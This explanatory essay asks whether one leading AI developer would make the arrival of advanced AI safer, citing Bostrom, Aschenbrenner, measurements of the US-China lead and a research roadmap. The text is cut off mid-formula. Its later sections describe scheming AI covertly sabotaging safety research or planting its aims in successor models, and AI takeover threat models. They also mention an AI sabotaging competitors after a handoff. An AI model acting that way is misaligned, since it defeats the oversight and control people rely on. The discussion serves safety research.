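# Would a single leading AI actor make the transition to advanced AI safer?

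## What is the case for a single leader?

Companies in the United States, China and elsewhere are trying to build AI systems that equal or surpass people at most intellectual work. Such systems include artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human ability across a broad range of tasks, and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond any human. Some writers argue that their arrival would be safer if one actor were clearly ahead of the others. They say the leading actor could use its advantage to make its systems safe, would feel less pressure to race, could keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, and could make decisions alone that many actors would have to negotiate. Opponents reply that having a single leader concentrates too much power and leaves nobody to correct its mistakes.

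### The terms

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this the control problem in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He separates it from the political problem of ensuring that those who hold powerful AI use it for the common good. Solving one does not solve the other, since a perfectly aligned system controlled by a dictator does what the dictator wants.

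The leader is the actor (a company, a state or a joint project) with the most capable AI at a given time. A follower is any actor behind it that is still developing frontier AI. The lead is the time the nearest follower would need to reach the leader's present capability, regardless of how many followers there are.

A leader can use only part of its lead for safety work. A follower who steals the leader's model weights, the numbers learned in training that encode the model's abilities, can close the gap overnight. A careful leader will also hold some months in reserve in case it has misjudged its rivals. The rest is the usable lead. If theft and copying take five months of a twelve-month lead and the leader keeps three in reserve, it can spend four on safety work.

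Racing pressure is the incentive to cut safety work for fear that a rival will pull ahead. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, uses a wider category, "competitive dynamics", that includes the resulting behaviour. In this category, developers or states rush to build and deploy AI for strategic or economic advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems.

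A world is unipolar if one actor is so far ahead in AI that no other can match or check it, and multipolar if several can. A decisive strategic advantage is one large enough for its holder to prevail over all others combined. Bostrom describes it in terms of complete world domination, which, as the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out, may require much more than the ability to destroy. In 2014, members of an online reading group discussed whether the United States had such an advantage in 1945, in the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7*. One thought the country could have dominated the world with its first atomic bombs if it had been willing to use them on Soviet cities. Another doubted this because the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. Grace added that even if the country could have dominated the world,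 a small group inside it could hardly have done the same.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a simple model of when a lead becomes decisive. They imagine two power-seeking AIs, the second of which starts later by some lag. The first AI prevails if

attack time < lag + defence time,

where attack time is how long the first needs to prepare and carry out an attack, and defence time is how long the second needs to protect itself. With a lag of around 60 units of time, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, the first AI almost certainly wins. With a lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and the same defence time, its chance falls to about 0.3 per cent. So a lead of a given length can be overwhelming or harmless, depending on how fast its holder can turn it into force.

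*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines the last term, singleton, as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A singleton doesn't require a leader in AI. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so would a moral code that almost everyone accepted and enforced. An AI leader that nobody can match also doesn't have to become a singleton, because it may leave other governments to run their own affairs.

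### From Bostrom to Aschenbrenner

Bostrom's note, published in 2006, focused on coordination problems that a world of independent powers might be unable to solve, such as arms races with new weapons and a race to colonize space that uses up common resources. He also warned that when a single state goes bad, others can overtake it, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for reform, but "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad". He thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. He suggested that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could create one by using its superiority to stop others from catching up, an idea that later writers took up.

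In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom added a model of a race between AI teams. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group summary of part of the book's fourteenth chapter, outlines the model. Each team's performance depends on its capability minus a penalty for its safety precautions, so a team can raise its chance of coming first by dropping precautions. As a correction, the summary adds that a winner that has neglected safety may be left with a ruined world, so teams would keep some precautions, though fewer than they would all prefer. Bostrom's remedy in that chapter was collaboration, starting early if possible, on the principle that superintelligence should serve all of humanity.

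Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned this line of thought into a national strategy in the chapter *the free world must prevail* of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argues that superintelligence will confer a decisive military advantage, and compares it to the advantage the coalition had in the 1991 Gulf War. With a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, the coalition lost 292 soldiers and killed 20,000 to 50,000. He suggests that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could produce an equally lopsided outcome. He considers a safety treaty unstable because whoever broke it could quickly gain the decisive advantage. He therefore favors an alliance of democracies with what he calls a healthy lead.

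Aschenbrenner writes that with a two-month lead, the United States would race without restraint through the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. With a two-year lead, it could "cash in" part of the lead, for example by pausing for six months at a critical point or by moving a large share of its computing power to alignment research. Once its victory was beyond doubt, it would offer China and other adversaries noninterference and a share of the benefits in return for rules on safety and proliferation. He uses the two figures as illustrations and does not derive them from any estimate of how long alignment takes. His premise that a lead of a few months could be militarily decisive also conflicts with his safety premise, because it gives a follower a strong reason to sabotage the leader before the lead becomes decisive. Aschenbrenner himself expects strong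 incentives for first strikes.

One present-day advocate is Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who has defended American export controls on chips as a way to achieve a unipolar world led by democracies. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, the technologist Ramez Naam (2026) instead regards concentrated power as the greatest risk and favours broad access to AI.

### The four claims

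Bostrom's 2017 paper contains a version of each of the four claims, because he asked what would be lost if openness narrowed the gap between developers. The premise that the case depends on most is in italics.

The claim about a margin for alignment runs as follows:

1. An aligned system costs more time, money or capability than an unaligned one.
2. A developer with a rival close behind cannot pay that cost without losing the lead to someone less careful.
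3. A developer with a long lead can pay it and stay ahead, and will choose to.
4. *The work that fits into the usable lead is enough to align the system.*
5. So a long lead makes an unaligned superintelligence less likely.

The extra development time or loss of speed that comes with making an AI safe is called the alignment tax. Bostrom describes both forms. A safety mechanism might need six months of work after the AI is otherwise complete, or a safe AI might run a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. The leader might have to accept the slower AI only until better methods arrive. Beren Millidge's *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) explains why the tax especially worries people who expect a singleton. There would be only one attempt at alignment, so if the first team to finish failed, it wouldn't help that the second team knew how to succeed. But the argument for a single leader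 works only if the tax is the right size, since a two-year lead is ample for a problem that takes six months but of little use for one that takes twenty years.

The claim about racing starts from motives:

1. Developers cut safety work when they fear that a rival will overtake them.
2. A longer lead weakens that fear in the leader.
3. *Fear of being second is the leader's main reason to hurry.*
4. Followers stay too far behind to cause a catastrophe of their own.
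5. So a long lead means more safety work where it matters most.

There is some evidence that position in a race affects behaviour. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who lagged chose "Unsafe" more often. Participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The result fits the idea that a comfortable leader takes fewer risks, but it also makes the premise about followers harder to accept, since a long lead leaves the other side far behind. If *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is right that unsafe development is both faster and easier, there is a real danger that a reckless follower could make up lost ground. A leader may also hurry for reasons unrelated to rivals, such as revenue or the wish for the benefits of AI sooner. The experiment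 cannot show how much those reasons matter to a company or a government.

Nonproliferation, the effort to keep dangerous AI capabilities out of additional hands, supplies another argument:

1. Advanced AI will bring means of mass destruction within reach of whoever has it.
2. The more independent holders there are, the likelier it is that one of them uses those means, on purpose or by accident.
3. A leader can protect its own systems from theft.
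4. *It can also stop others from developing equivalent systems themselves.*
5. So a single leader makes such a catastrophe less likely.

Bostrom's example is an engineered microorganism that is cheap to make and very costly to defend against. Suppose each holder independently has a one per cent chance of releasing it each year. The yearly risk of a release rises from one per cent with one holder to 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 39 per cent, with fifty. Even *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay in favour of many actors, lists the spread of AI-enhanced biotechnology and cyberattack tools among the risks of having them. Preventing this spread is hard because a leader that secures its own research does not stop a rival from doing the research independently. Aschenbrenner's model for prevention is the nuclear regime, in which the United States, backed by its military power, helped other countries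 with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for restraint. A leader would need comparable rewards and threats to offer a similar bargain.

The claim about coordination is the oldest of the four:

1. Some dangers disappear only if every holder of advanced AI observes the same limit.
2. Each additional holder makes agreement harder, and a large group probably contains at least one member who refuses.
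3. *A single leader behaves as a unitary actor, with one set of aims and one decision at a time.*
4. It needs no consent from anyone outside.
5. So a single leader can impose limits on which many actors would fail to agree.

Real organisations have factions. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) mentions that teams inside one project could race each other. A merger can therefore turn a rivalry between projects into one within a project, where outsiders see less of it. The conclusion also concerns only the power to impose a limit, not whether the leader would choose a wise one, which is part of Bostrom's political problem.

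### Four things called a single leader

Writers use "single leader" for arrangements that differ greatly in power. A company a few months ahead of its competitors is a single leader in the weakest sense. It can delay a release or move staff to safety work, but it cannot forbid others to train models. A single national project would merge a country's developers and give them state backing. A single international project would bring rival states into a common effort, as Bostrom proposed in 2014. A singleton would have no rivals.

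An argument for one of these can fail completely for another. A singleton avoids arms races by definition, because it has no rival at the top level, but a company four months ahead is still in a race. So a singleton's freedom from arms races is not an argument for such a company.

National and international projects are just as easy to confuse. An international project reduces racing by including the rival, while a national project excludes the rival and may alarm it. Forethought considers the American case, in which pooling computing power could enlarge the lead over China and leave more time for a later pause. But China might centralise in response and try harder to steal model weights, bureaucracy might slow the American project, and pausing a project meant to beat China might be politically difficult at the crucial moment. Forethought concludes that centralisation is probably harmful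 on balance, mainly because it concentrates power, but stresses that it is very unsure.

Objections to one kind of single leader do not always apply to another either. Fear of rule by a small clique is a strong reason to oppose a corporate or military takeover, but Bostrom observes that someone with this fear could still favour a singleton, because a singleton can be democratic. Conversely, people under a bad singleton would have nowhere else to turn, whereas customers and governments can leave a leading company that behaves badly, and a competitor can replace it.

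### The number of developers and the gap between them

The number of developers and the length of the leader's lead are separate quantities, though much of the debate treats "fewer developers" and "a longer lead" as one proposal. Imagine one world with two developers a week apart, and another with ten developers of whom the best is two years ahead of the next. The margin claim implies that the world with ten is safer, because its leader has more time before a rival catches up. But if every developer's system is already dangerous, the nonproliferation claim implies that the world with two is safer, because there are fewer developers to watch.

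The two quantities affect each other. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the lag between the first AGI and the second to shrink as more groups try to build one, just as a marathon with more runners tends to have a closer finish. According to Bostrom, openness adds developers and narrows the gap between them, since everyone works from the same algorithms. A merger can lengthen a lead without making anyone's AI better. If two American companies are level and the nearest Chinese developer is eight months behind, the lead is zero before the companies merge and eight months afterwards. If the Chinese developer is instead between the two companies, the merger removes a competitor but may not change the lead.

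### Safer than what, and against what?

People who disagree about whether a single leader would be safer often have different alternatives in mind. Aschenbrenner compares a healthy lead with a neck-and-neck race, which is about the worst alternative. Forethought compares one Western project with several under competent regulation, where developers might even compete to look responsible. In that comparison, a single project loses most of its safety advantage.

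Several developers could also agree to slow down together. Amodei himself called for this in September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *To slow down or not?*, he proposed independent evaluators inside each frontier company, common standards among democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments such as China. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) suggests why such an agreement might be necessary. In its model, two firms compete while safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits grows as AI capability gets further ahead of safety. Under the simplest assumption about that risk, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as capability can, so better research alone would not end the race.

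The most radical alternative is for nobody to build superintelligence. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that it doesn't matter who builds it first, because no developer is close to being able to align such a system. On this view, a lead is useful only if the leader uses it to stop.

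Whether a single leader is safer depends as much on the danger being considered as on the alternative. For misalignment, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new AGI has a ten per cent chance of being aligned. A unipolar world then has a ten per cent chance of a good outcome, while in a world with many AGIs, about ten per cent of them will side with humanity. They tentatively prefer the world with many AGIs, provided the AGIs do not fight persistent wars with human casualties. Bostrom doubts that having many AGIs would make people safer, because copies of one design may share a flaw, and the existence of many competing humans did little for the other hominid species. A single leader looks much better if the danger is mass-casualty weapons in many hands, but worse if the danger is tyranny, unless somebody can hold the leader to account.

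In *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (2026), Naam puts the burden of proof on those who think AI is too dangerous for a plural world. In the later interview, he says he would change his view if he had reason to believe that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction.

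## How large a lead could one actor have, and could it keep it?

In 2026 the most capable AI company was usually weeks or a few months ahead of its nearest competitor, and American companies as a group were roughly seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Nobody had the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner imagined. Estimates of these leads come mostly from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions and tasks that researchers use to score AI models. Benchmarks miss some important things, especially the models that developers have not released.

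### Weeks between companies

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models held first place in turn, for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 held it longest, for 98 days.

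A company can lead for longer than any of its models because it often replaces its own leading model with a better one. OpenAI's o1-mini held first place for 96 days before OpenAI's o1 displaced it, so the company led for 194 days without a break. But a company's lead over its competitors shrinks as they catch up. If a competitor overtakes a model seven weeks after its release, the model's maker was seven weeks ahead on release day but only one week ahead six weeks later. Some changes in first place also mean little, since Epoch counts any increase in the score, even one within the margin of error. Epoch expects that several models' stays in first place would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

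The companies were close in spring 2026. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had 159.4 points, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 155.1. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so OpenAI's lead over Google amounts to a little over two months of progress. All four models' margins of error overlap.

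### Months between the United States and China

Chinese developers are further behind. Epoch AI compared the best Chinese and American models on each day from 2023 to late 2025 and found an average gap of seven months. The shortest gap was four months, and the longest was the fourteen months it took for a Chinese model to surpass GPT-4.

Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, while the leading American models are closed and available only through their developers. Comparing open and closed models is therefore close to comparing the two countries. For each day from January to May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three in an earlier study covering 2023 to 2025. The lag rises to six months if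 the open model must score higher than the closed one, rather than come within the margin of error. The average gap was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

Other estimates fall in or near this range. The business magazine Inc. Russia reported that NIST, the American standards institute, put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, about eight months behind the American frontier in April 2026. Ahmed (2026) gave the newest figure in late November, warning in the article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind their competitors.

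The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), by contrast, reports a shrinking gap. In the Bloomberg Intelligence analysis it cites, the best Chinese models trailed US models on benchmark scores by about 15 per cent early in 2026, 9 per cent in May and 3 per cent in October. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, compared with 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. These results could still fit a lag of six or seven months, because the lag implied by a difference in scores depends on how fast scores are rising. If the top score on a test rises by two points a year, a follower two points behind is a year behind.

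The choice of test matters just as much. When the Chinese company Moonshot announced its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 benchmarks. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. So Moonshot could claim to be ahead of models from two American companies and still be behind the best one.

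For safety, the lead in dangerous abilities may matter more than the lead on general tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured this lead for cyberattacks in July 2026. It compares models on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, and on simulated company networks that a model must attack from start to finish. On the short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because there are fewer networks than tasks. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about abilities other than cyber.

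### What the measurements miss

The company at the top of a public index may not have the best model, because developers do not release everything they have. Anthropic gave its model Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026. Epoch's table lists an early version without a score, and in June Epoch counted GPT-5.5 Pro as the leader. But AISI, which tested Mythos Preview, ranks the model's advance in cyber ability among the largest it has seen. Followers hold models back too. The Chinese company Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of its model GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Epoch still expects its figures to understate the gap between closed and open models.

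Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests. Open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, and Epoch AI suspects the developers of open-weight models optimise harder for the public ones. A developer's own report may include only flattering results. Epoch AI reduces this problem by running tests itself and adding independent leaderboards, but says its index still has the limitations of the benchmarks it uses.

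All these lags measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, but the lead is the time the follower still needs to reach the leader's current level. The two are equal only if the follower matches the leader's past pace. AISI makes this point about its own finding that GLM-5.2 matched models from before the advances of April 2026. That finding does not show how soon an open-weight model will match Mythos Preview.

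A later test suggests that this may take longer. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports an average score of 32 per cent for Kimi K3 and 76 per cent for the leading American models. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none. Yet a company can be far behind in a dangerous speciality and almost level in general ability. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of economically useful work, Kimi K3 had scored 60 and Claude Opus 5 had scored 63.

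### Could policy produce a lead of one to two years?

Anthropic believes the United States could have a much longer lead over China. In *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, the company puts the current lead at several months or more and says it may be possible to "lock in a 12-24 month lead". To do this, the US government would have to stop chip smuggling, restrict Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and prevent the copying of American models. In that scenario, China would not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030.

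The argument rests on computing power, or compute, which developers need to train and run models. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans, according to which the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much compute as its American competitor Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It also cites a study estimating that with stricter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. That lead is smaller than Nvidia's lead over Huawei, partly because the estimate covers all the compute each country could use rather than one year's output of two companies.

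Anthropic does not show how it gets from compute to months, but a rough calculation makes the range plausible. A follower that has one eleventh of the leader's compute and doubles its own every year would need about three and a half years to reach the leader's present amount. If better methods also halve the compute needed for a given capability every year, the follower would match the leader's present capability in about 21 months. This assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader, and so far Chinese developers have stayed much closer than their compute alone would suggest. Anthropic attributes this to smuggling and copying, while Bloomberg Intelligence credits growing expertise and skill in adapting models to Chinese chips. If the second explanation is mostly right, tighter enforcement will add fewer months to the lead than Anthropic expects.

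Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends. Its Chinese competitors are cheaper. In AISI's tests, one run against a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Rules that cut these competitors off from American chips and models would protect Anthropic's sales. The estimate could still be right, and some independent observers share its premise. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI and criticises American anxiety about China, agrees in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that a shortage of advanced chips and memory is holding Chinese developers back.

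Even if the estimate is right, the lead would belong to the country rather than to one developer. Anthropic's favourable scenario has a few leading companies, all American. Each could be two years ahead of China and still only seven weeks ahead of the next American company. If one company paused for six months, it would lose its lead over the other American companies, though the country would still be ahead of China. To use the national lead for safety, the American companies would have to merge or agree to slow down together, or the government would have to make them.

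### How a lead shrinks

A follower catches up by getting something with less effort than the leader spent on it. The fastest way is to steal the leader's model weights. This gives the follower the leader's current model but not its chips, so the follower can run fewer copies and will probably take longer to train a successor. A leader with much more compute could therefore eventually rebuild its lead, but a plan that relies on being far ahead at a particular moment would fail. For this reason, Forethought considers the American lead less valuable the more likely China is to steal the weights.

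Distillation is slower, but it is harder to prevent because it uses the same access that paying customers have. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic says that Chinese companies do this through thousands of fraudulent accounts. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of using outputs from Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3.

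Distillation can copy only what the leader's model shows its users, which may explain Kimi K3's uneven results. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for cyberattacks, so a model trained on Claude's answers would learn from few examples of such attacks. According to The Decoder, the test supports this explanation, because the testers switched off such safeguards on the American models and found abilities that the public can hardly access. But the same pattern could arise if Moonshot had tuned Kimi K3 to popular general benchmarks. If The Decoder is right, a leader can protect its most dangerous abilities from distillation by withholding them, though it would lose the revenue they would bring.

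Followers can also buy or rent compute that export controls were meant to deny them. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced chips to China. According to press reports that Anthropic cites, the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. This was possible because American export law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close this gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May.

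Researchers who change employers take their knowledge with them. The United States has lost less to China this way than famous cases suggest. Moonshot's chief executive and Tencent's chief AI scientist both returned to China from the United States, but Qian cites research that followed 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 of them still at such institutions in 2025. Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth as much and have less compute for experiments. Neither obstacle applies when a researcher moves between two leading American companies, so staff moves threaten one company's lead more than the country's.

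Publication is the only one of these leaks that the leader fully controls. Bostrom's point that openness narrows the gap between developers applies to papers about methods as well as to weights. When a follower publishes, more developers can catch up with that follower, but the leader's distance from its nearest follower doesn't change. For example, when Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3, every developer in the world can start from that model.

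### How a lead grows

A leader could pool the compute of several developers. If two equally advanced companies merge, the new project can train a model with twice the compute that either could have used. Forethought notes that bureaucracy, a loss of innovation, or a matching merger in China could offset this gain. It adds that China might try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, which the supply of advanced chips depends on.

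Pooling also has mixed effects on theft. One project has fewer security systems to defend than several, and it could draw on the government's best protection. But it would also be a more valuable target, so attacks might come earlier and be more serious. If it grew larger than the separate projects combined, spies would have more staff and buildings to exploit. Forethought is unsure whether theft would become more or less likely overall. It adds that a government could also provide or require strong security for several separate projects.

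Export controls lengthen a lead by slowing the follower. Executives at top Chinese AI companies call the shortage of compute a chief constraint, and Anthropic reports that they blame the controls for it. The follower can respond by using its chips more efficiently. DeepSeek says that V4.1 Flash needs a quarter as much fast memory as its predecessor to keep track of a conversation, and the company is working with Huawei on software for Chinese chips. Anthropic argues that such improvements don't replace compute, because developers need compute to discover them. On this argument, the leader's advantage compounds because more chips allow more experiments, which produce better methods.

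AI that speeds up AI research could make a lead compound faster. If a leader is six months ahead and uses its best model internally to work 50 per cent faster for a year, it makes eighteen months of progress while the follower makes twelve, and its lead grows from six months to twelve. If the leader then sells the model and the follower also becomes 50 per cent faster, the follower can cover those twelve months of progress in eight. Anthropic says that Chinese developers already use American models in their own research, so the leader gains much less from a research tool it sells than from one it keeps. The difference in capability that a twelve-month lead represents depends on takeoff speed.

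### From measured lead to usable lead

The usable lead, the part that can go to safety, follows from a subtraction:

usable lead = measured lead − further leaks − reserve.

Epoch finds that Chinese models are seven months behind, a gap that already reflects past smuggling and distillation. To avoid counting these leaks twice, a leader should subtract from its lead only the further losses it expects, for instance because a new lead gives others a stronger motive to steal.

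Suppose the American companies have merged into one project, and the nearest Chinese developer is seven months behind. The project expects additional distillation and departing staff to save the follower one month. It also estimates a one-in-six chance that its weights will be stolen. A theft would eliminate the remaining six months, so the expected loss from theft is another month. The project holds three more months in reserve, because Epoch's scores could mean a lag of four months as easily as seven. The usable lead is 7 − 2 − 3 = 2 months. If the follower keeps its present pace, the project could stop work on new capabilities for two months, or work at half speed for four.

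The average combines two very different outcomes. The project has three months to use if nobody steals the weights, but a theft wipes out the entire lead, including the reserve. Better security adds a month to the average and also lets the project commit to a pause with less fear of losing everything partway through.

With a measured lead of 18 months, the middle of Anthropic's range, the same deductions would leave 13 months for safety. A company seven weeks ahead of its closest competitor would have no time left for safety, because a three-month reserve alone is longer than its lead.

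The reserve is the least certain number, because it depends on how much risk the leader will accept. Amodei argued in September 2026 that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, so they should make the lead as large as possible. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down. In the example above, if the measured lead grew from 7 months to 18 and the leader raised its reserve from 3 months to 14, the usable lead would still be 2 months.

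## How much alignment work can a lead of months or years buy?

How much alignment research a leader can do with a usable lead of two months, as in the example of the merged American project, depends on how much of the work its own AI can do. That in turn depends on how capable the AI is when the leader stops to do the research.

In an alignment roadmap that accompanies the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen explain how a company could use its lead. In the main scenario, published in July 2026, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The roadmap mainly concerns a world in which governments reach no such agreement and a responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead of its competitors. The company's leaders are willing to make large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months, to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, in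 which misaligned AI systems seize power from humans, but they still lean towards proceeding. Greenblatt and Larsen call the roadmap a very rough draft, and they expect real companies to act much less reasonably.

### From preparation to handoff

The first of the roadmap's four phases, preparation, has already begun and lasts until AI speeds up the labour in AI research and development about threefold. Greenblatt and Larsen consider AI before that point too weak to pose a major existential risk directly or to transform safety research, so the company has little reason to use up its lead yet.

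In the second phase, AI does much more of the research, but could also sabotage that research. Greenblatt and Larsen worry about scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. A scheming AI could plant its aims in the next model, or do poor safety research on purpose so that nobody discovers the scheming. Until it can trust its AI, the company relies on control techniques, safeguards meant to prevent a catastrophe even if the AI is misaligned. Researchers also study scheming in models they have deliberately misaligned, and look for ways to get the AI to do sound research rather than work that only looks good. Meanwhile, the company keeps making its models more capable.

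The third phase is the pause, which uses up most of the lead. By default, it starts when the AI has enough general ability to take over AI development and technical safety research. The AI may still be misaligned, so the company stops raising the AI's general abilities and works on making it trustworthy. The company tests the AI for scheming and trains it to do honest, competent work on problems whose answers people can't easily check.

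The pause ends with the handoff, when humans let AI systems run further AI development and safety work, make the strategic decisions, and deal with outside dangers such as a careless competitor. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, by Greenblatt and Julian Stastny, recommends handing off to an AI that is barely capable enough for this work. Such an AI is less likely to scheme than a stronger one, and people can check its work more easily. An AI no cleverer than the best human experts might still run more than 30 times as fast as they do.

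At handoff, the AI only has to be good enough to build a successor that is more aligned and wiser than itself, which can then do the same for the next one. Greenblatt is fairly confident that AI systems can improve themselves in this way, but he doesn't know how hard it is to build the first AI that is good enough. If the company can't build it, it could still use AI for particular tasks, but it would need some other way to end the race safely.

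Some of the lead has to remain after the handoff, because aligning each successor takes time and competitors are still catching up. Greenblatt tentatively gives a well-prepared AI a better than 90 per cent chance of managing the remaining risks with a small or moderate lead, for example one month. A cautious company would want this reserve in addition to the three months set aside in the earlier calculation in case the leader misjudged its rivals. The AI might also gain time after the handoff by negotiating with competitors, sabotaging them or sharing its alignment methods. According to Redwood Research, the company probably won't know how much lead the AI needs, so it will have to guess how much of its lead to use before the handoff.

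Joshua Clymer, another safety researcher, also wants a responsible developer to aim for a handoff. He thinks human researchers should focus on safely replacing themselves with AI, and let their replacements design a safe superintelligence. The developer could hand over the whole task once, or hand it to an AI that later passes it to a more capable one. It could also start by using an AI only as an adviser on whether people should trust that AI with the larger task. This would give the developer another opinion before the irreversible handoff, but people would still need evidence that the advice was honest.

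### Why pause late?

Greenblatt and Larsen want the company to pause late because a month of pausing is more productive when AI does more of the research. By then, researchers can also study a system closer to the ones they fear. This reasoning assumes that the risk of takeover before the pause is fairly low compared with the risk afterwards. If it is high, a takeover may happen before the company can use those more productive months.

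They would pause earlier in some circumstances. If the company's safeguards stop working before its AI is ready for handoff, continuing becomes much more dangerous. Even then, a company with a short lead might accept some of this danger to save time for preparing the handoff. A company with a very long lead can pause early and still have enough time for a second pause later.

Poor security is another reason to slow down early. Suppose American companies coordinate with each other, but China keeps stealing their models and algorithms and makes little progress of its own. Racing ahead would mostly give China better models to steal, and the Americans would lose almost nothing by slowing down. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest that the Americans could then limit their pace to what China would manage on its own.

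Waiting to pause also has a downside if AI is much better at some kinds of research than at others. Programming is easy to check, so developers can train AI to do it well, but safety research includes confusing conceptual questions on which even experts disagree. If AI is comparatively bad at these questions, it may speed up AI development enormously before it can take over safety research. The pause would then begin with a system that was already superhuman at building more powerful AI.

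A company may discover during the pause that it needs more time than it has left. It can then hand off to an AI it doesn't trust, build a more capable one in the hope that it will work faster, or let itself be overtaken. Building a more capable AI uses up more of the lead and makes scheming more likely, so it could leave the company worse off. Greenblatt and Larsen take seriously the option of being overtaken, in which the company could put all its resources into safety and offer the results to whoever leads next. They doubt its chief executive would agree.

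Greenblatt and Larsen don't expect a lead of up to a year to make the transition safe. They warn that even if a responsible company follows their plan, an AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome. The company has too little time to become confident in its AI, and it will sometimes proceed despite a substantial risk because it considers its competitors more dangerous. The figure of 90 per cent applies only if the company has already reached a good handoff, so it doesn't contradict this warning.

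### How much faster would the research go?

AI can speed up some safety work much more than the rest. Thousands of copies of an AI can work around the clock to write code, search the literature, create training data and look for flaws in a model. But a training run still takes time on a given set of chips, no matter how quickly an AI plans it, and a test of how a model behaves over several days takes several days. People also need time to understand new findings and decide whether they trust the AI enough to hand the work over to it.

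More chips allow more experiments at once, but they don't help when each experiment depends on the result of the last. Anthropic describes such a sequence on its alignment science blog. Researchers audit a model during training, try to identify the cause of any misalignment, and restart training from an earlier point. They repeat this until the model appears well aligned or repeated failures force them to change their plans.

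Suppose each attempt takes four weeks, two for finding the cause and planning a fix, and two for retraining and another audit. If AI makes the first half 20 times faster, it takes less than a day, but the second half still takes two weeks. In five months the company can then make about ten attempts, only twice as many as before.

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, gives the general result. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and the rest continues at its old pace, the overall speed-up is

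1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

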